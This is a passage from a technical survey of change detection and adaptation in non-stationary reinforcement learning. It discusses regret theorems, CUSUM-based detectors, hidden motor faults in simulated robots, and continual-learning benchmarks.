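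*DARLING* applies the same idea to problems with states. When its base learner is optimal for a fixed environment, its regret grows like $\sqrt{SAH^3N_TT}$, which matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. MASTER's bound for this case, if it holds, is $H$ times as large.

Both theorems assume that changes are large enough to detect and far enough apart for the agent to collect evidence before and after each one. *DARLING* also assumes that random actions can reach every state with at least some minimum probability at each step of an episode.

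The required gap between changes can be very long. In a problem with 8 states, 2 actions and 50 steps per episode, run for 50,000 episodes, the theorem's schedule gives one probing episode in about 1,850, or 27 in the whole run. Even if random actions reached all states equally often, each combination of state, action and step would get fewer than two observations on average. If a detector needed only 20 observations of each combination before the first change, the theorem would apply only to runs of about 50 million episodes or more. That is still impractical, though far below the $10^{19}$ episodes that MASTER's tests would need in tabular problems, according to the *DARLING* paper.

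The experimental results are much better than this arithmetic suggests. Over 50,000 episodes, *DARLING* earned more reward than every method it was compared with on ten benchmarks, with up to about 660 changes per run. DAL had lower regret than the methods it was compared with in nine kinds of bandit problem, although its lead narrowed when changes were frequent. But neither set of experiments enforced the required gaps between changes, so the theorems don't explain the results. In the bandit problems with finite sets of actions, DAL's detector also used the learner's ordinary data, which the proof leaves out. This probably mattered a great deal, because with ten probes and 50,000 rounds the schedule allows about 166,000 rounds between probing cycles, which is longer than the whole run.

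DAL's theorem doesn't cover gradual drift, but Gerogiannis and colleagues tested DAL on it. They changed the hidden parameters by a small random step every round and compared DAL with WeightUCB, which gives recent data more weight and was told the true amount of variation. With the smallest steps, WeightUCB had 7.3 times DAL's regret in one kind of bandit and 3.4 times in another. With larger steps, WeightUCB did better than DAL in two of the three kinds tested. For DAL, a slowly drifting environment is almost the same as a fixed one until enough change accumulates to be worth a restart, but fast drift makes the learner's estimates wrong before the detector has enough evidence.

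A restart is also wasteful if the change doesn't affect which action is best. *Non-Stationary Lipschitz Bandits* (Nguyen, Gaucher and Vernade, 2025) therefore counts only significant shifts, defined by how much total reward the agent would lose by ignoring them. The agent chooses actions from a continuous range, where similar actions earn similar rewards. If it divided the range into 64 bins, detecting a shift of 0.1 would take on the order of $64/0.1^2$, or 6,400 rounds. The paper's algorithm instead combines evidence from coarse and fine bins, which lets it find large shifts sooner.

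### Earning reward or gathering evidence

Forced exploration gives up some reward, and in the 2024 experiments the benefit didn't always make up for the loss. Versions of the detector that used only the bandit algorithm's own choices had lower regret than GLR-klUCB, which forces exploration. The best policy for earning reward and the best policy for detecting a change are often different, so an agent has to decide when to use each.

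A shop that orders stock every morning illustrates the conflict. Suppose average daily demand rises from 2 items to 4. With only 2 items in stock, the shop sells out on most days both before and after the change, and never learns how many more it could have sold. With 5 items, it observes much more of the demand. If demand is Poisson-distributed, a day's sales provide an average of 0.25 units of evidence for the change with 2 items in stock and 0.67 with 5. By CUSUM's delay formula, with a threshold of 9.21, detection takes about 36 days with 2 items and 14 with 5. But unsold stock costs money, so the shop would not want full shelves all the time.

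Chen, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with an Abrupt Model Change*, measured detection delays in a simulated shop with room for 5 items. When demand rose from 2 to 4, an agent that followed its learned ordering policy took 175 days to detect the change, while one that kept the shelves full took 19. When demand fell from 4 to 1.8, they took 228 and 96 days. The gap depended on the detector's settings. In one case where demand fell from 3 to 1, the delays were only 22 and 17.5 days.

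Banerjee, Liu and How had earlier proposed a strategy for an agent that knows the dynamics before and after the change. The agent compares a CUSUM statistic with two thresholds. While the statistic is below the lower threshold, the agent follows the policy that maximizes reward. Between the thresholds, where it has some evidence of a change, it gives up some reward to follow the policy that best reveals one. If the new observations suggest the earlier evidence was noise, the statistic falls and the agent returns to the reward-maximizing policy. If the statistic passes the upper threshold, the agent declares a change.

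The 2023 version does not require known dynamics. The agent learns its ordering policy by Q-learning and applies CUSUM to its rewards, comparing each one with the average and spread of rewards from an earlier stable period. In the simulated shop, demand fell from 4 to 1.8 on day 1,000 of 5,000. Over 10,000 runs, the two-threshold agent collected more reward after the change than a single-threshold agent, with about 1% false alarms for both.

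The designer gave the agent the most informative policy, which for a shop is always to fill the shelves. In other problems, the designer may have to find this policy by simulation. After an alarm, the agent also reset its Q-values to numbers chosen for the new level of demand, so the designer needed some idea of the change in advance.

Chen, Banerjee and colleagues also give a short proof sketch that detecting a change and then switching policies is close to optimal. If the agent knows both regimes and the environment changes once, its loss relative to an agent that knows the change point is at most the average detection delay times the largest possible reward, plus a small constant. With a delay of 18 steps and rewards of at most 1, the loss is at most about 18. The bound weakens as the delay grows, and it leaves out the reward lost while learning a new regime.

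The two-threshold strategy can also miss a change. If the reward-earning policy produces no evidence of the change, the statistic never reaches the lower threshold and the agent never starts looking for it. For example, a walker that doesn't use its faulty knee would not detect the fault. DAL's scheduled probes cover such cases because the agent makes them whether or not it suspects a change.

An agent can also choose probes based on the evidence so far. In a variant of DAL, the agent still tries every probe regularly but spends the remaining probing rounds on the ones whose histories show the strongest signs of change. Over a million rounds, this cut the average detection delay from 7,482 rounds to 3,288 and the regret by 13%. Over 50,000 rounds, it cut the delay from 1,624 to 1,030 but left the regret almost unchanged.

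### From tables to neural networks

Most of these theorems cover bandits, problems with small tables of states and actions, or problems that are linear in features known in advance. *DARLING* cannot handle infinitely many actions because it needs a separate history for each one it monitors. DAL allows continuous actions, but only in bandits, where it monitors a grid of them. Suppose every action lies between 0 and 1 in each dimension, the reward changes no faster than the action does, and every change in the environment alters some action's reward by at least 0.2. The grid then has 11 points per dimension, or 121 probes for two motors and almost 1.8 million for six.

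The theorems for MASTER, DAL and DARLING turn a regret bound for a fixed environment into one for a changing environment. Soft actor-critic and DreamerV3, which use neural networks, have no fixed-environment bound in continuous control. A designer could still restart either of them after an alarm, but the theorems would not apply. MBCD also uses neural networks, but comes without a proof that CUSUM's guarantees carry over to them.

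*Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies this kind of analysis to the transformers used for in-context reinforcement learning, and its technical material includes MASTER's schedule of copies. A proof that a transformer can imitate an algorithm gives the transformer, at best, that algorithm's guarantee plus some error from the imitation. If the algorithm is MASTER, the transformer's guarantee has the same gap in its proof and the same thresholds that no practical run can reach.

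## Why is continuous control hard for these methods?

A robot almost never returns to exactly the same state, so it has to generalise from similar situations. This makes it harder to notice a change in its environment, tell that change from the effects of its own learning, decide which conditions count as one regime, and reuse old skills.

### Faults in joints that the robot seldom uses

CUSUM gains evidence only from steps on which the old and new regimes would produce different outcomes. In the earlier worked example, detection took about 18 steps. If the policy uses a damaged joint on only one step in 20, the average evidence falls from 0.5 to 0.025 units per step and detection takes about 370 steps.

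If the policy never uses the joint, the delay has no limit. Nguyen and Huynh call this a dormant change.

A heavy load can also go undetected. *RoboAda* (2026) describes a robot policy with frozen weights and a separate module that estimates, from the robot's own motion, how the body now responds to commands. When the body carried out only 30%, 50% or 70% of each command, the estimate reached the true value within four to six chunks (short sequences of actions that the policy issues together). Every movement reveals that fault, but a heavier object affected the estimate only once the robot was holding it.

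The robot can look for dormant faults by deliberately testing its joints. On six simulated robots, Nguyen and Huynh weakened one motor that the current task did not need, and allowed each method a small number of tests. The table shows the percentage of faults each method detected.

| Robot | Random tests | Best of six other methods | Nguyen and Huynh's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 99.0 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
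| Hopper | 88.0 | 98.5 | 98.5 |
| Walker | 30.5 | 77.0 | 73.5 |
| Half-cheetah | 8.5 | 33.5 | 75.0 |
| Ant | 8.5 | 32.5 | 55.5 |
| Humanoid | 3.5 | 24.0 | 16.5 |

Detection gets harder roughly in line with the number of motors, and the swimmer has two while the humanoid has 17. A few tests can cover every joint of a swimmer but not of a humanoid, where even the best method missed three-quarters of the faults.

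A method's return also depends on more than how many faults it detects. On the hopper, Nguyen and Huynh's method and the closest competing method detected equally many faults, but theirs earned a return of 0.994 and the other earned 0.892. The difference probably comes from their method's estimate of the motor's remaining strength. On the humanoid, all eight methods earned nearly the same return, so the missed faults had little effect on the tasks that followed.

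Tests take time, which limits how many faults the agent can detect. It detected 20% of them when it could make only two tests before its next task, and 48% when it could make four. On a real robot, tests can also cause damage. Domberg and Schildbach give the example of a factory inspection robot with a faulty joint. It may do best to limp to a safe place and wait for a mechanic, since further tests could worsen the fault or endanger nearby equipment. A rover on another planet has no mechanic, so it has to keep testing even if this strains the machine.

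Theory gives little guidance on how much testing is enough for a robot. The guarantee for *DARLING* in small problems assumes that random actions can reach every state with some minimum probability. This is impossible with infinitely many states, because the probabilities would add up to more than 1. The paper therefore has a second version for problems whose dynamics and rewards are linear in known features, where the agent only has to cover enough directions in feature space to notice a change. But a neural network learns its features during training, so the designer of a walking robot can't list those directions in advance.

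A less demanding approach is to explore where the agent has already seen signs of a change. *Reactive Exploration to Cope with Non-Stationarity in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds a bonus to the agent's reward when its predictions fail, which draws the agent back to the parts of the environment that have changed. This helps the agent map a change it has already encountered, but if a joint never moves, a change to that joint produces no prediction errors and therefore no bonus.

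### Alarms when nothing has changed

As a policy improves, it takes the robot into new states. When a walker that has learned to walk begins to run, its environment model makes larger errors because it was trained on few fast strides, even though the physics is the same. Domberg and Schildbach warn that a world model may appear to have converged before the policy starts exploring a part of the state space where the model has had little training. Their detector largely avoids this problem by starting only after training has converged, which isn't possible for an agent that learns throughout its life.

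MBCD's ensembles deal with part of this problem. In Alegre and colleagues' half-cheetah experiments, the statistic for a new regime rises only when the 18 prediction errors, each divided by its predicted standard deviation and squared, add up to more than 72. Suppose that in a new, faster gait every prediction is wrong by three times the standard deviation of the noise. If the networks all make the same mistake, the sum is about 180, the statistic gains 54 per step, and the agent raises a false alarm on the second step. If the networks disagree by as much as they are wrong, the predicted variance is ten times as large, so the sum is only 18 and the statistic stays at zero. Half that disagreement would also prevent the alarm.

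The wider variance also hides real faults. In a familiar gait, MBCD would detect on the second step a fault that shifts every quantity by three noise standard deviations. In the fast gait, with independent errors of both kinds, the total comes to about 34, and the agent doesn't detect the fault until its model has learned the gait. Even an agent that estimates its own uncertainty accurately can therefore miss faults in situations its policy has only just reached.

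Another remedy is to train the model on data from the current policy, so that it keeps up as the policy changes. *TAM* (2026) shows how much the source of the data can matter. Its module reads a robot arm's recent history and corrects the motor torques, which changes the histories it reads next. In 20 simulated trajectories, the arm's physical parameters changed abruptly. The original module took 4.6 seconds to reduce the joint error to its usual 1.83 degrees. After fine-tuning on histories that included its own corrections, the module reached that level in 1.7 seconds and settled at 1.10 degrees. Also giving it a record of its past corrections reduced the error to 0.64 degrees. Without any correction, the error was about 14 degrees.

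An agent that keeps training its model as its policy changes also adapts that model to slow changes in the environment. This is useful if the agent has only one model, but it can be harmful if the agent keeps a library of them. The model of a healthy robot gradually becomes a model of a worn one, without the agent detecting a change.

Some false alarms have causes other than learning. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes changes in the dynamics, in the observations, and in how a computer runs the policy. For example, engineers often round a network's weights to fit it on a small chip, which can alter the actions it selects. A detector that compares behaviour, such as BADA, could then report a new environment when only the arithmetic had changed. An environment model is less prone to this error because it takes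 the action as an input.

The experimenter can also make stable dynamics appear to change. If someone resets the world without telling the agent, a resource that the agent has used up reappears, and the dynamics look inconsistent. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (October 2026) makes this point as part of a broader argument against resets.

Even a real prediction error may not need a response. In *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap*, Li, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a trained policy on the Atari game Pong with random screen blackouts covering 15 steps. The score fell from 21 to 15. Only two of those steps caused the loss, and one of them led the agent to lose a point about 64 steps later. To find the two steps, the paper's algorithm replaces what happened in one part of the run with what the world model would have predicted, then simulates the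 rest to see whether the score recovers. It discards the parts that make no difference and divides the others again. Eleven rounds were enough for a run of about 1,860 steps.

This method works in hindsight and needs a world model that can replay the run reliably, so it can't replace a detector. After an alarm, it could help an agent decide whether to relearn anything.

Cautious updating can also make an agent rely more on a safe fallback policy. Nguyen and Huynh's agent updates its estimate of a motor's remaining strength only when a test result is more probable with a fault than without one. This rule made the agent more reliable. When they removed it, the average error of the strength estimate rose from 0.22 to 0.27, and the agent's lower estimates of its return were too high slightly more often, in 29% of cases instead of 27%. But the agent used its fallback policy 64% of the time with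 the rule, compared with 15% without it, and the reward it lost relative to the best policy was about the same in both versions.

### Conditions without natural borders

Friction, load and motor strength can take any value, so any border between groups is partly arbitrary. Examples are how LLIRL grouped goals and how MBCD merged wind with calm air.

A calculation shows what a group costs. Suppose a motor delivers a fraction $G$ of each command, and the agent multiplies its commands by a constant $c$ to compensate. Nguyen and Huynh choose the $c$ that minimises the average of $(Gc - 1)^2$, which is

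$$c^\star = \frac{\mathbb{E}[G]}{\mathbb{E}[G^2]}.$$

If one group covers every motor strength from 50% to 75%, all equally likely, the best single factor for scaling the agent's commands is 1.58. A motor at 50% then delivers 79% of the intended effect, and one at 75% delivers 118%. If the agent splits this group into two, the motors at the edges of the weaker half deliver 89% and 111%, so halving the error takes twice as many groups.

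The number of groups grows much faster when several conditions vary together. Four levels each of friction, load and motor strength make 64 combinations. Four levels of strength for each of the half-cheetah's six motors make 4,096. A robot would encounter only a few of these combinations, but most of those it encountered would be new, and it would have to learn a policy for each. Adding a policy or an output layer for every task also makes storage grow in proportion to the number of tasks, which *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* describes as a drawback of such methods.

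An agent can avoid borders between groups by estimating the changing quantity itself. *RoboAda* fits a scale and an offset to the robot's response, so a motor at 57% strength doesn't need a separate group. In tests with commands at half strength, the robot at first covered half the distance its world model predicted, but the correction made up most of the difference within four chunks. Rapid Motor Adaptation also produces a continuous estimate. *RoboAda*'s scale and offset can describe a weak motor or a load, but not a cable that ties two joints together.

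An agent that models each factor separately needs fewer models to cover combinations. With four levels each of friction, load and motor strength, it needs 12 models instead of 64. MOSAIC-MR and FANS-RL separate rewards from dynamics for this reason. *Benchmarking World Models for Continual Learning on Compositional Tasks* (2026) tests the idea with a final task that combines parts of the earlier ones, measuring how much faster an agent learns it than one starting from scratch. Physical factors may not separate so neatly. For example, a weak motor changes how hard the foot pushes, which affects whether it slips.

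Another option is one shared policy with a memory. *Task-Agnostic Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced 3RL, which combines soft actor-critic with a recurrent network that summarises recent states, actions and rewards. On a sequence of 10 simulated robot-arm tasks, 3RL learned only four. It learned the last three of these faster than agents with a separate network for each task, which suggests that the shared network reused something it had learned earlier. Performance was lower when updates for different tasks pulled the shared weights in opposite directions (correlation −0.75).

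3RL's policy receives no task label, but its training uses separate buffers for the current task and earlier ones, so it still requires a signal when a task ends.

Evidence on gradual change is thinner than on abrupt change. In Colombo's tests, training on recent data mattered more than having a library. PT-DQN, by Anand and Precup, divides each value estimate into a permanent part, which changes slowly and holds what stays true across conditions, and a transient part, which learns quickly and fades. The agent adds the two to choose its actions, so it never has to decide where one regime ends. They tested it with rewards that changed on a hidden schedule during a single uninterrupted run. Those experiments used discrete actions, so it is unknown how well the division would work for controlling a robot's joints.

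### Old knowledge that helps less than expected

An agent that correctly recognises a related regime may still gain little from what it learned there. Mesbah and Wu examined this in *Before We Adapt* (October 2026) with two agents that learn environment models, Dyna-Q and TD-MPC. Mesbah and Wu divide a regime into behavioural rules, such as what an action does, and physical details, such as where the walls are. Their experiments changed only the physical details, so in principle the agents could have reused everything they had learned.

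Mesbah and Wu trained each agent for 100,000 steps in one room of a grid world, where it could turn left, turn right or step forward. They then froze its model and measured its one-step prediction errors in other rooms. When the agent observed its direction and its position on the whole map, these errors rose in the new rooms. In the clearest test, they moved the same room by 26 or 39 squares without changing anything in it. The errors rose, and rose more with the longer move.

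When the agent instead observed its distance from the nearest obstacle on each side, its predictions stayed much more accurate. With both kinds of observation, the results fell in between. TD-MPC's learned representation did not remove the problem, although a network could in theory learn to ignore irrelevant map coordinates.

The study measured prediction errors rather than lost reward, and a grid with three actions is far simpler than a robot. The coordinates also moved by two or three room widths, outside the training data, where there is no reason to expect a neural network to predict well. Mesbah and Wu acknowledge that the representation plays a role and that distances suit this kind of change unusually well. The result still matters for robots, because a change detector based on prediction error would report a new regime in a room with exactly the same rules, and the agent would begin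 to relearn something it already knew.

The largest transfer experiment discussed here, from *Continual World* (Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues, 2021), used a simulated robot arm and a sequence of 10 tasks, such as closing a tap and pushing an object. The agent went through the sequence twice, with a million steps per task. The experimenters told it when each task began. The table shows averages over 20 runs, with forward transfer defined as in the AMSC experiments.

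| Method | Final success rate | Forgetting | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep training the same network | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| Freeze part of the network after each task (PackNet) | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| Protect the weights that mattered for old tasks (EWC) | 0.60 | 0.02 | −0.17 |
| Store and replay all past data | 0.12 | 0.07 | −1.34 |

To estimate what a good agent should achieve, Wołczyk and colleagues trained agents on pairs of tasks and measured how much learning the first helped with the second. For each task, they took the earlier task that helped most, and the average benefit was 0.46. No method reached half of that. Most methods avoided forgetting only by learning new tasks more slowly than an agent that started from scratch.

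Surprisingly, forward transfer fell on the second pass through the same tasks, from 0.32 to 0.08 for the network that simply kept training and from 0.21 to 0.17 for PackNet. This was partly because the agent emptied its replay buffer and began with random actions at each new task, which damaged skills it already had. In separate tests, keeping the buffer or exploring with the current policy improved transfer between identical tasks.

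These figures don't show that a library would fail, because each task in the second pass used a fresh output layer. The agent therefore never retrieved its old policy, whereas MBCD would have. *Continual World* is better evidence about new tasks that resemble old ones, where the agent has no finished policy to retrieve and must build on partial knowledge.

Later results on arm tasks from the same collection are no more encouraging. On one sequence of tasks, *Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a forward transfer of −0.29 for continued training, −0.11 for PackNet and −0.06 for progressive networks, which add a new network for each task and connect it to the old ones. *Reset & Distill* (2024) found that learning one task often harmed learning of the next, even with only two tasks. The effect depended on the tasks, their order and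 the learning algorithm. With soft actor-critic, for example, learning a pushing task first did little harm to the next task, but the agent learned pushing tasks less well when they came second.

Small changes within the same task are easier to adapt to. Domberg and Schildbach's model car needed about 10,000 steps to adapt to slippery rear wheels, a quarter of what it had needed to move from the simulator to the real track. They conclude that larger changes take longer to adapt to, although each figure comes from a single run.

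Models pretrained on many robots and tasks may also reuse more of what they have learned. *Towards Long-Lived Robots* (2026) trained such a model on four real-world tasks in turn, with 20 demonstrations of each new task and five of each old one. Its method scored 80.0 on a measure of adaptation to new tasks, while three other methods scored between 46.3 and 58.8. It also forgot less. But the robot did not have to detect that its task had changed. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026), another study of pretrained robot models, also leaves out detection, because the policy receives its task as a written instruction.

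*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* makes a general argument from gaps like this one. It lists ten properties that a long-lived agent should have, among them learning without task labels, boundaries or resets, staying within a fixed budget of memory and computation, and transferring old skills to new goals. According to the paper, no known published evaluation shows one agent with all ten. The paper calls its own list opinionated, so that finding alone proves little. Its examples are more persuasive. LiSP, an agent that plans with learned skills, kept a simulated hopper and ant running through changes of target speed without resets or boundary signals, but it started with a set of recorded data and knew the reward function. 3RL infers its task without either of those aids, but it relies on resets and, in training, on task boundaries.

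### What the main experiments tested

As early as 2009, Basso and Engel's *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Continuous Time and Space Scenarios* extended the idea of adding environment models as needed to continuous states, using simple linear models on a changing pendulum. Their agent did almost as well as a hypothetical agent with extra sensors that made the environment look stationary. Later experiments used harder tasks, but the information given to the agent varies too much between them for their scores to be comparable.

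| Experiment | What varied | Regimes | Start of regime given? | When the agent could switch | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sugimoto and colleagues, MOSAIC-MR | Pendulum's target and wind | 4 | No | Any step | MMRL, one controller |
| Nagabandi and colleagues, MOLe | Crawler's direction, crippled leg | 3 | No | Any step | Four ways of adapting or not adapting one model |
| Xu and colleagues, Gaussian process mixture | Half-cheetah's torso mass | 2 | No | Any step | Mixture of neural networks, four single models |
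| Alegre and colleagues, MBCD | Half-cheetah's joints, wind, target speed | 4 kinds | No | Any step after a warm-up | SAC, MBPO |
| Wang and colleagues, LLIRL | Target speed of three robots | 50, in 4 groups | Yes | Once per period | Four single policies that keep training |
| Kumar and colleagues, Rapid Motor Adaptation | Friction, load, motor strength, ground | Continuous range | No | 10 times a second | Randomised training, true vector |
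| Colombo, Game-MBCD | Motors weakening, target speed drifting | Continuous drift | No | Any step | MBCD, one model trained on recent data |
| Chen and colleagues, SeCBAD | Ant's running direction | New value at each change | No | Any step | VariBAD, recurrent and per-step policies |
| Yang, CAWM | Walker's gravity or motor strength | 2 per run | Yes, in the main comparison | At the change | Passive agent, restarted model |
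| Domberg and Schildbach | Joint faults, real car's track and tyres | 2 or 3 per run | No | After an alarm | No other method |
| Nguyen and Huynh | Strength of one unused motor | Healthy, or one of several faults | No | After tests, before the next task | Seven ways of choosing tests |
| Wołczyk and colleagues, *Continual World* | Arm's task | 10, each twice | Yes | At each new task | Seven learning methods |

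Most of these changes are abrupt and large. Only Colombo's experiment has steady drift, and only Nguyen and Huynh's is designed around a fault that the current policy hides. No experiment in the table combines drift, hidden faults and the return of earlier conditions, although a working robot would face all three. Pan and colleagues observe more generally that practical benchmarks often divide experience into a sequence of fixed tasks.

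The experiments also compare library methods mainly with agents that have a single policy or model, and latent-vector methods mainly with one another. LLIRL comes closest to comparing the two kinds of method because it includes a recurrent baseline, but that baseline was trained on target speeds, not faults. No study in the table tested a library and a method like Rapid Motor Adaptation on the same faults with the same amount of training data.

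Two further problems are easy to miss in simulation. In many simulated tasks, a walker that falls starts again in a safe posture, while a real robot has to get up or wait for help. Researchers also often measure old skills only at the end of each new task. This can miss what *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* calls the stability gap, a sharp loss of earlier skills at the start of new learning that later partly reverses. Even a temporary loss of skill matters on a real robot, because a brief loss of balance can break it.

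Real-robot trials fill some of these gaps. The four-legged A1 robot and Domberg and Schildbach's car both coped with physical changes they were not told about, but neither trial tested whether the robot recognised a condition it had met before.

Newer benchmarks have begun to change the world in the middle of a task. *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests robot policies in pairs of runs that share the same actions up to a chosen moment. One run then continues as before, while the other undergoes one of eight kinds of event, such as a change in the scene's geometry, the robot's observations, the clutter or the available path. Comparing the two runs can separate failures that the event caused from failures that would have happened anyway, and the unchanged run could also reveal an agent that reacts when nothing has happened. Many of these events are visible to a camera, but a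 weak motor looks like a healthy one until the robot moves it.
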